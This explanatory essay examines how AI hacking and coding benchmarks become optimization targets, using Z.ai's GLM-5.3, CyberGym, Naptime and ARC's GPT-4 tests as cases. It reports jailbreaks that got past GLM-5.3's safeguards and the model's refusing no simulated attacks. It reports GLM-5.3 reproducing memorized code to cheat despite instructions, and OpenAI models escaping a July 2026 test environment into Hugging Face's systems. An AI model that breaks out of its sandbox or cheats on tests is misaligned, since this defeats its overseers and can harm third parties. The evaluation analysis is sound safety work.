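Even when a law requires testing, someone has to choose the tests. Many of the best-known ones are public, so developers can train their models to do well on them. CyberGym, which researchers at UC Berkeley built to measure hacking ability, and SWE-bench Verified both have histories detailed enough to show whether developers do this. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced a record CyberGym score for a new model, and on the same day delayed part of the model's release because it was so good at hacking.

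### From a risk measure to a launch figure

When OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, its safety framework had a risk category called model autonomy. The ability to complete software engineering tasks alone was a key part of that category's Medium risk level. The original SWE-bench gives a model the code of a real open-source project and a description of a problem in it, then runs hidden tests on the model's fix. Some of those tests checked for details that the description never mentioned. In one task, a correct fix failed unless it produced a particular warning message word for word.

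Faults like this made models look less able than they were, which is a serious error in a danger test. OpenAI recruited 93 programmers to review 1,699 of the tasks, with three reviewers for each, and discarded 68.3% of them. One reviewer's serious objection was enough to remove a task. With the best open-source scaffold, GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the final 500 tasks, compared with 16% of the original set.

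These repairs made the test more useful as a warning. They also made it more useful for advertising, because a good programming model no longer lost so many points for correct work. Developers soon featured the score prominently in their launches.

| Date | Model | Score its developer reported |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | GPT-4o | 33.2% |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (updated) | 49.0% |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62.3% |
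| May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.7% |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 74.9% |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% |

The companies used different scaffolds, so small differences in the table mean little.

The test had much less effect on what OpenAI released. In January 2025 OpenAI rated o3-mini Medium for autonomy, the first of its models to reach that level, citing better programming and research engineering. Its framework allowed the release of Medium models, so the rating didn't require OpenAI to limit the release. Three months later OpenAI rewrote the framework and dropped autonomy from the categories it formally tracked. The programming score remained a standard launch figure for most of another year.

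OpenAI stopped reporting the score in February 2026 and advised other developers to do the same. It had audited 138 tasks that its o3 model often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that every leading model it examined could reproduce the original human repair, or specific details of the problem, for at least some tasks, so the models had evidently seen parts of the benchmark in training.

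The audit implies that at least 82 of the 500 tasks, about 16%, were faulty. A model that had never seen the answers would therefore struggle to score much above 84%, however good it was at programming. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) gave Claude Mythos Preview 89.6%. CAISI used 489 of the tasks and counted the share of test cases that a repair passed, so its figure isn't strictly comparable. But a score in that range could reflect memory of the answers as well as programming skill.

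Models could have memorized answers without anyone aiming at the test, because the tasks come from public code. OpenAI had warned in 2024 that models trained on internet text had probably seen them. Better evidence of targeting comes from training tasks built in the same format. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, collected 2,438 such tasks from other Python projects. Training on them raised the share of problems that models solved on SWE-bench Verified and the smaller SWE-bench Lite by up to 19 percentage points.

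So SWE-bench Verified did become an optimization target, though for a skill that customers were already paying developers to improve.

### How CyberGym works

CyberGym has 1,507 tasks from 188 open-source projects. Each concerns a real flaw that OSS-Fuzz, an automated testing service, found between 2017 and April 2025. The model has to write an input that triggers the flaw, usually by making the program crash in a way a checking tool can detect.

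This isn't the same as finding a new flaw, as the technology company noze points out in *GLM-5.3* (2026). When CyberGym's makers looked for new flaws, they got 759 crashes in software that already had the relevant fix. Checking these by hand revealed 9 distinct, previously unknown flaws, or about one for every 84 crashes. The score also depends heavily on how much the model is told about the flaw beforehand. In one comparison, the same model with the same scaffold succeeded 3.45% of the time with the least information and 17.12% with the most.

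Z.ai's score on the test nearly doubled in six months, between GLM-5 (February 2026) and GLM-5.3 (August). Z.ai submitted scores of 23.5% for GLM-4.7, 43.2% for GLM-5 and 68.7% for GLM-5.1 to the public leaderboard, and later reported 77.2% for GLM-5.2 and 84.5% for GLM-5.3. Another published figure for GLM-5 is 48.3%.

However, CyberGym was not a selling point at every one of these launches. CAISI noted in July that Z.ai had reported no hacking scores of its own for GLM-5.2, released in June. Z.ai published the 77.2% figure when it needed a comparison for GLM-5.3.

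### One score as advertisement and warning

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August with a post titled "GLM-5.3: Frontier Coding with Emergent Cyber Capabilities". In the company's own tests, the model came first of eight on CyberGym, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 (83.8%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (83.6%). Its lead over Fable 5 was about 11 of the 1,507 tasks, which could easily be due to chance because each task was attempted only once.

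Z.ai promoted the model partly on its hacking ability. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* quotes co-founder Tang Jie calling it "built to code" and "ready for cyber defense". Z.ai also opened a public register of software flaws and said its models had found more than 2,400 of them. According to noze, partner organisations had submitted many of the entries, with 56% coming from a single security firm, so the total measures the whole programme and not just the model.

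Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that on the same day, Z.ai warned that GLM-5.3 was so capable at finding and exploiting flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks. During that time, it would test the model, strengthen its controls, and let selected security partners use the model in controlled environments. Baptista and Chen add that Z.ai planned to reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users.

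Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that anyone could download the weights from 28 August, exactly two weeks after the launch. According to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), the licence requires a security review only from organisations with more than $10 billion in annual revenue that want to offer the model to others as a service. The download page later showed about 410,000 downloads in a month.

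There is reasonable evidence that GLM-5.3's hacking ability caused the delay. Z.ai gave it as the reason, and the company had already published the weights of the less capable GLM-5.2. But the delay put little burden on Z.ai, because customers could use GLM-5.3 through its service throughout the two weeks, and a warning that a model is unusually powerful is also good publicity.

The delay doesn't seem to have produced strong safeguards. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has argued for restricting such models, so an independent check matters. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, ran GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated attacks, and the model refused none. Even good safeguards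 would have offered limited protection once the weights were public.

Defenders gained a little time, but by 18 August, Z.ai's register listed only 53 of its 2,436 flaws as disclosed. The rest were still under embargo, and the software's maintainers probably could not fix most of them in the ten days that remained. After that, anyone with enough computing power could use the same model to look for them.

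### Training on hacking exercises

Z.ai also trained GLM-5.3 to look for security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that Z.ai deliberately added data and tasks that rewarded the model for finding them. Z.ai hadn't intended such a large improvement in building attacks from those flaws, so its term "emergent" fits the attacks better than the bug-finding.

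This was intentional training in a dangerous skill, but it doesn't show that Z.ai had CyberGym in mind. A company that wanted to sell a good security tool would do much the same.

The connection between training and danger tests is easier to see in academic work. Cybench is a set of 40 exercises from professional hacking competitions, in which a player breaks into a system to find hidden text. Anthropic and government institutes have used it to assess models before release. In 2025, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues published two methods for training models on exercises of this kind, and tested the trained models on Cybench and two similar benchmarks.

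*Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* presents 658 exercises that a model can attempt in isolated software environments. Training on just 486 records of successful attempts raised models' scores by up to 11.6 percentage points. The best model, with 32 billion parameters, averaged 31.9% across three benchmarks.

*Cyber-Zero* went further and trained models without the environments. Competition players often publish accounts of how they solved an exercise. The team used language models to turn these accounts into imagined step-by-step sessions, including the computer's responses, and trained other models on them. The trained models' scores rose by up to 13.1 points.

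In both projects, the researchers measured their success with a danger test. They wanted to help openly available models catch up with closed ones, a goal that can serve defence as well as attack. Their training material came from competitions and players' written accounts, so hiding Cybench's own tasks wouldn't have stopped the researchers and would only have made their progress harder to measure and compare.

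Training exercises can also overlap with test exercises. CTF-Dojo took its exercises from a public teaching archive at Arizona State University. CTF-Archive, one of CAISI's hacking tests, uses 285 difficult exercises from a platform developed at the same university. A model trained on the archive might therefore have already seen some of the exercises in a government test.

OpenAI's Preparedness team released another danger test in October 2024, and this one did attract competition. MLE-bench consists of 75 past contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best machine-learning model for a given problem. OpenAI wanted to measure how well AI could do machine-learning engineering, a skill relevant to automating AI research. The best result at first came from o1-preview, which earned at least a bronze medal in 16.9% of the contests.

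OpenAI keeps a public leaderboard for MLE-bench, with entries from companies and universities. In 2025 a Chinese team announced a medal rate of 29.3% for its ML-Master system, in half the usual time. Researchers at Meta raised the rate on a smaller version of the test from 39.6% to 47.7%. Most of this effort went into the software around existing models rather than into training new ones. Still, it fits the prediction that tests of AI research are especially attractive as targets, since the entrants wanted better research agents and had an easy, automatic way to score them.

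### What would count as evidence of targeting

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) studied how much of a model's score on a safety test reflects its general ability. They combined many models' scores on ordinary benchmarks into a single measure of general capability, then checked how strongly safety benchmarks correlated with it. Several correlated strongly, including WMDP, a set of questions about knowledge relevant to weapons. A correlation of 0.9, for example, would mean that general capability accounted for 81% (0.9 squared) of the variation in scores between models. Only the remaining 19% could reflect special training, and that share would also include measurement error and all other differences between the models.

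To find targeting, one would look for a gain that general progress doesn't explain, and then for the same gain on tasks the developer had never seen. Let *D* be the gain on the published test from one model to the next, *G* the gain that general progress predicts, and *H* the gain on held-out tasks of the same kind and difficulty. The share of the extra gain that carries over to new tasks is

(*H* − *G*) / (*D* − *G*)

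Suppose general progress predicts a gain of 5 points, the published score rises by 20, and the held-out score rises by 14. The share is then (14 − 5)/(20 − 5), or 60%. The closer the share is to one, the more of the published score's extra gain reflects real skill rather than an inflated score.

Even a share near one wouldn't show whether the developer was trying to raise its test score or improve the underlying skill. To tell, one would need to know how the developer chose its training tasks, or see extra gains begin only after the test became public.

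### Whether general progress explains GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3 is a useful case because Z.ai started from the same base model as GLM-5.2. The company wrote in its launch post that "every gain comes from post-training", so a bigger or better first training run can't explain the gains. The remaining question is whether post-training improved the model in general or at hacking in particular.

Odds are a fairer way to compare the gains than percentages, since a model that already scores 80% has little room left. If *p* is the share of a test that the model gets right, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the gain is the new odds divided by the old. On CyberGym the odds rose from 0.772/0.228, or 3.39, to 0.845/0.155, or 5.45, a factor of 1.6.

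The table pairs each of three hacking tests with a general computer-use test on which GLM-5.2 scored similarly. The scores come from Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*.

| GLM-5.2's starting score | Hacking test | Growth in odds | General test | Growth in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | ExploitGym, two hours (3.3% to 12.1%) | 4.0 | Terminal Bench 3.0 (4.6% to 28.3%) | 8.2 |
| About 25% | ExploitBench (24.4% to 54.4%) | 3.7 | AutomationBench (26.2% to 48.2%) | 2.6 |
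| About 80% | CyberGym (77.2% to 84.5%) | 1.6 | Terminal Bench 2.1 (81.0% to 88.2%) | 1.8 |

The hacking score grew faster than the general score in only one of the three pairs. On CyberGym, the test closest to the skill Z.ai deliberately trained, the gain was slightly smaller than on the comparable general test. These figures don't clearly show that hacking improved beyond the general trend.

The comparison has weaknesses. ExploitBench awards partial credit for progress towards an attack, so its odds are only a rough measure. Z.ai also chose which tests to report, and may have trained towards the general ones too. If it trained towards Terminal Bench, that test isn't a neutral baseline.

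Independent results suggest the general improvement was real. GLM-5.3 scored 60 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combination of nine tests, 7 points more than GLM-5.2. It also ranked second on FrontierSWE, a set of difficult programming projects, while GLM-5.2 ranked fifth. Hacking draws on the same skills as programming and long computer tasks, so some of the rise in the hacking scores would have been hard to avoid.

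### When a score stops separating models

CyberGym scores became less informative as they rose. All eight models in Z.ai's comparison scored between 77.2% and 84.5%, yet their scores on ExploitBench ranged from 24.4% to 78.0%. GLM-5.2 was 6.4 points behind GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym but 52.1 points behind on ExploitBench. Open models looked nearly as capable as the best closed ones on CyberGym, but they were still far behind at building attacks.

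If several companies had targeted CyberGym by training on similar tasks, their scores could bunch near the top like this. But scores would also bunch there if most of the remaining tasks were very hard or faulty, as with SWE-bench Verified.

CyberGym probably made GLM-5.2 look better than it was. In Z.ai's comparison, the model came within a point of Anthropic's Opus 4.8. But in CAISI's own tests, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench and Opus 4.8 scored 38.1%. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, an earlier model from February 2026.

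CAISI also combined its tests in each area into a single estimate, which allows a rough check of whether GLM-5.2 was unusually strong at hacking. Its general ability matched that of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, so its hacking was about two months ahead of its general ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute, found less of an advantage. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks but only reached the level of Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on long simulated attacks. Differences of a month or two are too small to show that Z.ai had concentrated on hacking with GLM-5.2.

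The models rank in the same order on some tests. Kimi K3, another Chinese open model, scored 80.0% on CyberGym, slightly above GLM-5.2, and also did better when CAISI and the UK institute ran preliminary hacking evaluations on both. Outsiders could therefore still learn something from CyberGym about which open model was stronger, even though it was a poor measure of how far both were behind.

### What happened on other tests

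Several groups tested GLM-5.3 after its launch and generally found that its hacking ability was real. It completed 3 of Irregular's 13 simulated attacks at least once, which AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) describes as the best performance Irregular had recorded from an openly available model. The attacks required the model to move between machines on a network and recover when an approach failed, so they tested much more than the ability to trigger a known crash.

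Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3's ability to develop attack code had more than doubled since the previous version (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026). Z.ai also reported a doubling on ExploitBench. *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports a similarly high estimate from Anthropic.

Irregular also found a reason to distrust tests that use public code. It planted flaws in open-source programs and asked models to find them. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that memorized code played a part in about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original program can compare it with the altered one and see what has changed. Sometimes this gave GLM-5.3 an early clue, and sometimes it only confirmed what the model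 had already found. The model repeatedly reproduced code from memory even when Irregular explicitly told it not to.

CyberGym wasn't part of that experiment, but it has a similar weakness. The software flaws it uses were public by April 2025, and anyone collecting training data can get the corrected code. Z.ai removed the project history from the test environment and blocked most websites to stop models from looking up the answers, but a model could still reproduce answers it had memorized in training. Irregular had seen the same behaviour in closed models, so it may inflate every developer's scores.

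CAISI has a private programming test, PortBench, to compare with the public one. A model must rewrite a command-line tool in a different programming language, and hidden tests check the result.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 89.6% | 80.1% | 9.5 |
| Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 60.7% | 26.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 78.0% | 3.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.3% | 41.7% | 33.6 |
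| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.6% | 43.8% | 29.8 |

GLM-5.2 was 5.7 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public test and 36.3 points behind on the private one. We would expect this if its developer had trained towards SWE-bench or similar tasks. Opus 4.8 also fell from well ahead of GPT-5.5 to well behind it, so the pattern isn't confined to Chinese models.

But rewriting a whole program is a different job from repairing one fault, and a model might be worse at it. A fair value for *H* would require new tasks of the same kind as the public ones. OpenAI came closer when it built its private version of ExploitBench from more recent flaws. If testers regularly published scores on both old and new tasks, outsiders could estimate how much of each gain was real.

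### What withholding a test costs

Evaluators who worry about targeting can publish less, and there are several ways of doing so.

Keeping the tasks secret, as CAISI does with PortBench, gives developers nothing specific to train on, but it also prevents outsiders from checking for mistakes. OpenAI's reviewers found unfair tests in 61.1% of the SWE-bench tasks they examined, and outside scientists found many of the wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam. Both groups could do this because the tasks were public. A private test may have just as many errors, and far fewer people could notice them.

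Tests are also harder to keep secret when the model is closed. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, so Z.ai never saw the questions. It tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services, which meant sending the tasks to computers it didn't control. Their secrecy then depends on who can read the records. A test may therefore gradually leak to the companies with the most capable models, even if it stays hidden from developers whose models anyone can download.

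Another approach is to publish questions that come close to the dangerous knowledge without containing it. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) did this in *The WMDP Benchmark*, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and hacking. They removed the most sensitive material before publishing, and anyone can check the rest. But the questions measure background knowledge, which falls far short of the ability to make a weapon. They are also public, so a developer can train on them. The team wanted people to use the test as a target for lowering scores, by making models forget the hazardous knowledge. A low score can understate what a model knows, however, if the model learns to fail the questions while keeping the knowledge behind them.

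The Virology Capabilities Test, the 322 questions that OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra, covers more practical knowledge. Götting, Medeiros and colleagues (2025) described how they made the test but didn't publish all the questions. Readers can therefore learn who wrote and checked the questions and how well experts scored, but can't judge whether a particular answer is right.

An unpublished test isn't necessarily kept from developers. A company that runs the test on its own models needs the questions, and outsiders then have to trust it not to train on them. It is safer for an independent group to run the test, though the company still has to keep that group's questions from its own training teams.

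Evaluators can also keep the tasks private and publish only a summary. The UK institute reported that GLM-5.2 and another open model were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models at hacking, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models it tested in 2025. Defenders can use that gap to estimate how long they have to prepare before similar abilities are available to everyone, and developers get no exercises to practise on.

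A summary can still give outsiders a lot to examine. The institute said how many tasks it used at each level of difficulty, how many attempts each model had and how much computing power it allowed. It also warned that it probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it made no special effort at elicitation. Readers can question those choices, but they can't recalculate the result or find a faulty task.

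| What evaluators publish | What developers can train on | What outsiders can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on held-out tasks (PortBench) | Nothing, unless the tasks leak | Whether the tasks and scoring are sound |
| Proxy questions (WMDP) | The whole test | Whether the score predicts real danger |
| Methods and scores from an unpublished test (Virology Capabilities Test) | Nothing, unless a company that has the questions misuses them | Most individual questions and answers |
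| Summary results (the UK institute's comparison) | Nothing | The tasks and individual results |

None of these choices stops companies from competing over the results. If a summary names the open model that is best at hacking, the model's developer can boast about it, even if nobody outside the institute has seen the tasks. To prevent that, evaluators would have to withhold the ranking too, and then defenders would not know which model to prepare for.

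Withholding tests is also becoming a less effective way to hinder developers from training models to hack. Z.ai used AI agents to build many of GLM-5.3's practice environments and some of the scoring systems. CTF-Dojo and Cyber-Zero automatically turned existing material into training exercises. Developers who can make their own exercises have less need of anyone else's test, although a good public one still lets them measure progress and compare themselves with rivals.

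Tests of practical biology are harder to imitate than hacking tests, because software can't easily check whether advice about a failed experiment is right. A few hundred biology questions written and checked by specialists are therefore more useful to a developer, or to someone planning an attack, than a few hundred more hacking exercises. This makes the case for keeping tasks private strongest in biology, and it would be stronger if an independent group of virologists could inspect the questions on the public's behalf.

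## Whether drawing out dangerous abilities advances them

Evaluators can learn how to get more out of a model even if they keep a test's tasks secret. Elicitation often means building software that lets a model do something it couldn't do alone. If that software also works outside the test, the evaluators have both measured an ability and made it usable. How much harm or good this does depends partly on how soon somebody else would have built the same software.

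The best-documented case is a system called Naptime. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, described it in June 2024.

### A test that was also a tool

Earlier that year Meta had released CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark that includes tests of whether models can find and exploit errors in how programs use memory. Models did badly, and Meta's researchers concluded that language models weren't yet likely to disrupt hacking or the defence against it. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Project Zero, thought Meta had made the tasks unrealistically hard. A model had to read a whole program and reply with an input that would break it, without writing out its reasoning or trying anything first, whereas a human researcher would make a guess, test it and revise it.

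Naptime let models work more like that researcher by giving them tools for reading code, running small scripts and watching how a program behaved. Models could make up to 20 separate attempts of up to 16 steps each, and the system automatically checked whether any had succeeded. The best score on one group of tests rose from 0.05 to 1.00, a perfect score, and on a harder group from 0.24 to 0.76.

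Project Zero had been working on Naptime since mid-2023, mainly to automate the search for flaws that resemble ones already fixed, and Glazunov and Brand call optimizing for the benchmark "not the main goal" of their research. So Naptime is weak evidence that wanting to measure hacking leads people to build hacking tools, but better evidence that a good hacking test and a hacking tool can be almost the same software. Human researchers could also use elicitation software like Naptime to produce successful examples for training models.

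Even after benchmark scores improved twentyfold, Project Zero thought these systems needed substantial progress before they could meaningfully affect security researchers' daily work. Real programs are much larger than those in the benchmark, and they may not contain a flaw.

### Separating the tools from the model

The twentyfold figure combines the effect of the tools with the effect of extra attempts. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.02 with one attempt and 0.20 with twenty when Glazunov and Brand reran Meta's original prompt. Using Naptime, it scored 0.71 with one attempt and 1.00 with ten. The tools therefore explain most of the gain on the first group of tests.

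Naptime's tools explain less of the improvement on the harder group of problems. The team added software that detects crashes more reliably, and this alone doubled GPT-4 Turbo's score on a single attempt, from 0.16 to 0.32. Naptime then raised it only to 0.36. The team also found that many of the problems had an easy solution that Meta hadn't intended. Once they removed it, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.32 over twenty attempts without Naptime and 0.55 with it. That is still a large improvement, but much smaller than the headline figures suggest.

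The first group of tests also allows a comparison between better tools and a better model. These are the scores over twenty attempts.

| | Original prompt | With Naptime | Gain from the tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Gain from the better model | 0.01 | 0.79 | |

Moving from the weaker model without tools to the stronger model with them adds 0.81, but neither change does much alone. Upgrading only the model adds 0.01, and adding the tools after that adds 0.80. In the other order, the tools add 0.02 and the model upgrade adds 0.79. Averaging the two orders gives 0.41 for the tools and 0.40 for the model, which misleadingly suggests that each would produce about half the gain without the other. A model has to use several tools correctly in a row to benefit from Naptime, and weaker models couldn't do this reliably.

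Part of this pattern came from the prompt, which didn't mention that the model needed to exploit a flaw. Smaller models often failed to work this out. When the team added one sentence saying so, the score of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model, over twenty attempts rose from 0.26 to 0.72. The team expected GPT-3.5 Turbo to improve in a similar way, so the tools might have helped it much more with a clearer prompt. Somebody else would probably have soon found such a simple improvement.

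Programming tests don't settle the question either. A better scaffold raised GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite about tenfold, but later gains on SWE-bench Verified came from new models and new scaffolds together.

Since then, performance has probably come to depend more on the model and less on the scaffold, because the advantage that the UK AI Security Institute measured for the best scaffolds on programming tasks has narrowed. Companies now train models to use tools and work through long tasks, which leaves less for an outsider's scaffold to add. If hacking follows the same pattern, an evaluator who published something like Naptime today would advance the leading models less than Project Zero could have in 2024.

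### From benchmark tasks to real flaws

By October 2024 Naptime had grown into Big Sleep, a joint project with Google DeepMind. Google Project Zero (2024) reported Big Sleep's first discovery in real software, an exploitable flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw the day they heard about it, before it reached an official release. The Big Sleep team then tried to find the same flaw by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of varied inputs until something breaks, but had not found it after 150 hours of processor time.

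Project Zero thought a fuzzing tool built for a particular program would probably find flaws at least as well as Big Sleep. The team had also given Big Sleep recent changes to SQLite's code as starting points, which helped narrow its search.

The results became more useful over the next year. In July 2025 Google Cloud announced that Big Sleep, together with Google's intelligence on attackers, had identified another SQLite flaw, which was known only to attackers who were about to use it. But Google refused to give details, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability*, so outsiders can't tell how much of the work the agent did. Expert Insights' *Google AI Agent Identifies Vulnerabilities In Apple's Safari WebKit* (2025) reports that Big Sleep found 20 previously unknown flaws in its first year, and that it found five in the software behind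 Apple's Safari browser. A Google spokesperson, quoted by Dataconomy (2025), said that the agent found and reproduced each flaw without human intervention, and that a human expert checked each one before Google reported it.

In early 2026, Google's Chrome team built a new agent system around Gemini. One of the flaws it found had been in the browser for more than 13 years. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes Naptime and Big Sleep as earlier steps towards this work. It reports that Chrome fixed 1,072 security flaws in two releases, more than in the previous 23 combined, so the average per release rose more than elevenfold. SecurityWeek puts the total for 2026 at over 1,800 by late July.

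These totals don't measure what Naptime contributed. Google doesn't say how many of the flaws its own agents found, and people outside the company were also sending in far more reports. By March 2026, Chrome had already received more reports than in all of 2025. Google also used AI to sort the reports and write many of the repairs, so some of the increase in fixes came from faster repairs rather than better searching. A narrower figure covers Big Sleep and CodeMender, another Google tool, which helped keep more than 20 flaws out of Chrome in May 2026.

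Other teams were also close behind in 2024, or even ahead. At an event run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, a group called Team Atlanta had already found a less serious flaw in SQLite, which gave the Big Sleep team the idea of testing the same program. Since competitors were working on SQLite that year, AI bug-finding would probably have arrived some months later without Naptime, rather than years later, although nobody has measured the delay.

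Most of the published benefits went to defenders, as Project Zero wanted. Attackers have advanced as well. Google has reported finding an attacker with a working exploit for a previously unknown flaw, and it believes someone used AI to develop the exploit. The report doesn't connect the exploit to Naptime, and an attacker with a capable model wouldn't have needed Google's design.

### AutoGPT and the GPT-4 system card

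A more disputed story concerns Christiano's nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it gave ARC early access to test whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources. OpenAI reported in the system card, the safety document published with the model, that the versions ARC tested were ineffective at this. Two weeks after the release, Toran Bruce Richards, whose company was trying to apply video game software techniques in other fields, released AutoGPT, a program that lets GPT-4 break a goal into smaller tasks and work through them with little human input. It became very popular within days.

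In an online discussion about AI safety, one commenter suggested that AutoGPT's makers were inspired by reading in the system card about ARC's tests of whether models could act on their own. If so, the tests helped to popularize building autonomous agents. The commenter offered no evidence, and thought the tests had probably sped up this work by no more than a few weeks because many other people were already building similar systems.

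The dates fit the claim but are weak evidence for it. Know Your Meme's *Auto-GPT* begins the project's history on 16 March, two days after GPT-4's release, and Fortune (2023) reports that Richards uploaded the program on 30 March. But OpenAI released the system card and the model together, and a developer who had just got access to a much better model had an obvious reason to give it more to do, whether or not he had read about ARC. The project's early name, Entrepreneur-GPT, also suggests an interest in running a business rather than in ARC's tests. No known first-hand statement from Richards establishes where the idea came from.

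There is better evidence for the other half of the comment, that similar agents were coming anyway. The programs that Fortune described in April 2023 connected GPT-4 to LangChain, an open-source toolkit that developers were already using to link language models to other software. LangChain existed before GPT-4, which makes it stronger evidence than BabyAGI, a similar agent that appeared within weeks of AutoGPT. BabyAGI's maker could have seen the system card or AutoGPT itself, so it may not have been an independent invention.

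A rough calculation gives a sense of scale. Let *q* be the probability that the system card inspired AutoGPT, and *t* the number of days before someone else would have released an equally popular agent. The expected acceleration is

*qt* days

If there is a one-in-four chance that the system card inspired AutoGPT, and agents would otherwise have become popular with hobbyists three weeks later, the card brought that forward by an expected 0.25 × 21, or about 5 days. If the card certainly was the inspiration, the figure is 21 days. Both figures are illustrative, and they apply only to agents' popularity with hobbyists. AI as a whole would have advanced by less, because the leading companies didn't depend on AutoGPT.

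ARC's methods were not sophisticated. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), from ARC's evaluation team, later described "four simple example agents" that combined language models with tools. A capable hobbyist could have built something similar with little help. This simplicity made the agents fairly safe to describe, but it also weakened the test. Evaluators can avoid advancing the technology by using only methods that are already common, but they then learn less about what a determined developer could achieve.

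### Who already knows the methods

Christiano thought that language model developers already know most of what evaluators might teach them. Naptime largely supports this view. Glazunov and Brand based its design partly on published research, some of it from 2021 and 2022, on letting models reason in writing, interact with a program and use tools. Any leading company would have known about these techniques.

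Meta's benchmark complicates this a little. Meta was a leading developer, yet its researchers tested models without any of the techniques and drew a reassuring conclusion. Project Zero applied familiar ideas to a task it understood unusually well. Companies can therefore learn from a published evaluation even if it contains no new techniques, because it shows which known ones suit a particular dangerous skill. A company that cared about the skill could hire security researchers to work this out, but that would take time.

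People who use open-weight models can learn more from a published scaffold than the leading companies can. They have no access to the companies' private scaffolds, so a published design can save them work. Suppose a company's private scaffold solves 60% of a set of tasks, while the best public one solves 30% with a similar model. If an evaluator publishes a scaffold that solves 50%, everyone else gains 20 percentage points while the company gains nothing. Google Project Zero accepted this consequence deliberately, promising to keep sharing its research so that the gap between public and private methods would stay "as small as possible".

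In 2024, people using open-weight models could do little with Naptime. The team tried several models from Mistral, a French company known for publishing weights, and couldn't get them to work reliably as agents. Two years later, the open model GLM-5.3 could complete some simulated network attacks. Google has also adapted its own system to use open-weight models as well as Gemini.

A method can be harmless when an evaluator publishes it and become useful to attackers later, once the models that anyone can download are good enough to use it. By then, the evaluator can't take it back. New public methods can also make worst-case results like OpenAI's for gpt-oss out of date. It would make sense for evaluators to ask, before publishing a method, what the open models of the next year or two could do with it.

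### The July 2026 test and its consequences

OpenAI reduced its models' refusals for a July 2026 hacking test because it wanted to measure the most they could do. During the test, the models left the test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems.

Unlike the flu experiments, which created new viruses, the test didn't create the models' hacking ability. But elicitation contributed to the harm, because OpenAI had weakened protections that ordinary users would have encountered and given the models a task that rewarded hacking. OpenAI (2026) also concluded from the incident that abilities it had called theoretical worked on real systems, which test scores hadn't established.

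OpenAI reported several consequences. It deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model that had taken part, and restricted researchers' access to it. It also tightened controls on its computers "at the cost of research velocity". OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes larger delays:

- Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research work where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume.
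- It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.
- Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when the post appeared, and so was a good deal of work on Astra.

Some of the costs are ongoing. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use to run. If those models used half a project's computing power, monitoring would add about 10% to the total. Staff are also expected to pause a run if they can't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of the most serious alerts. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports experts' estimates that the computing for the investigation alone cost between $4 million and $15 million. She adds that OpenAI had never paused parts of its AI development over safety before.

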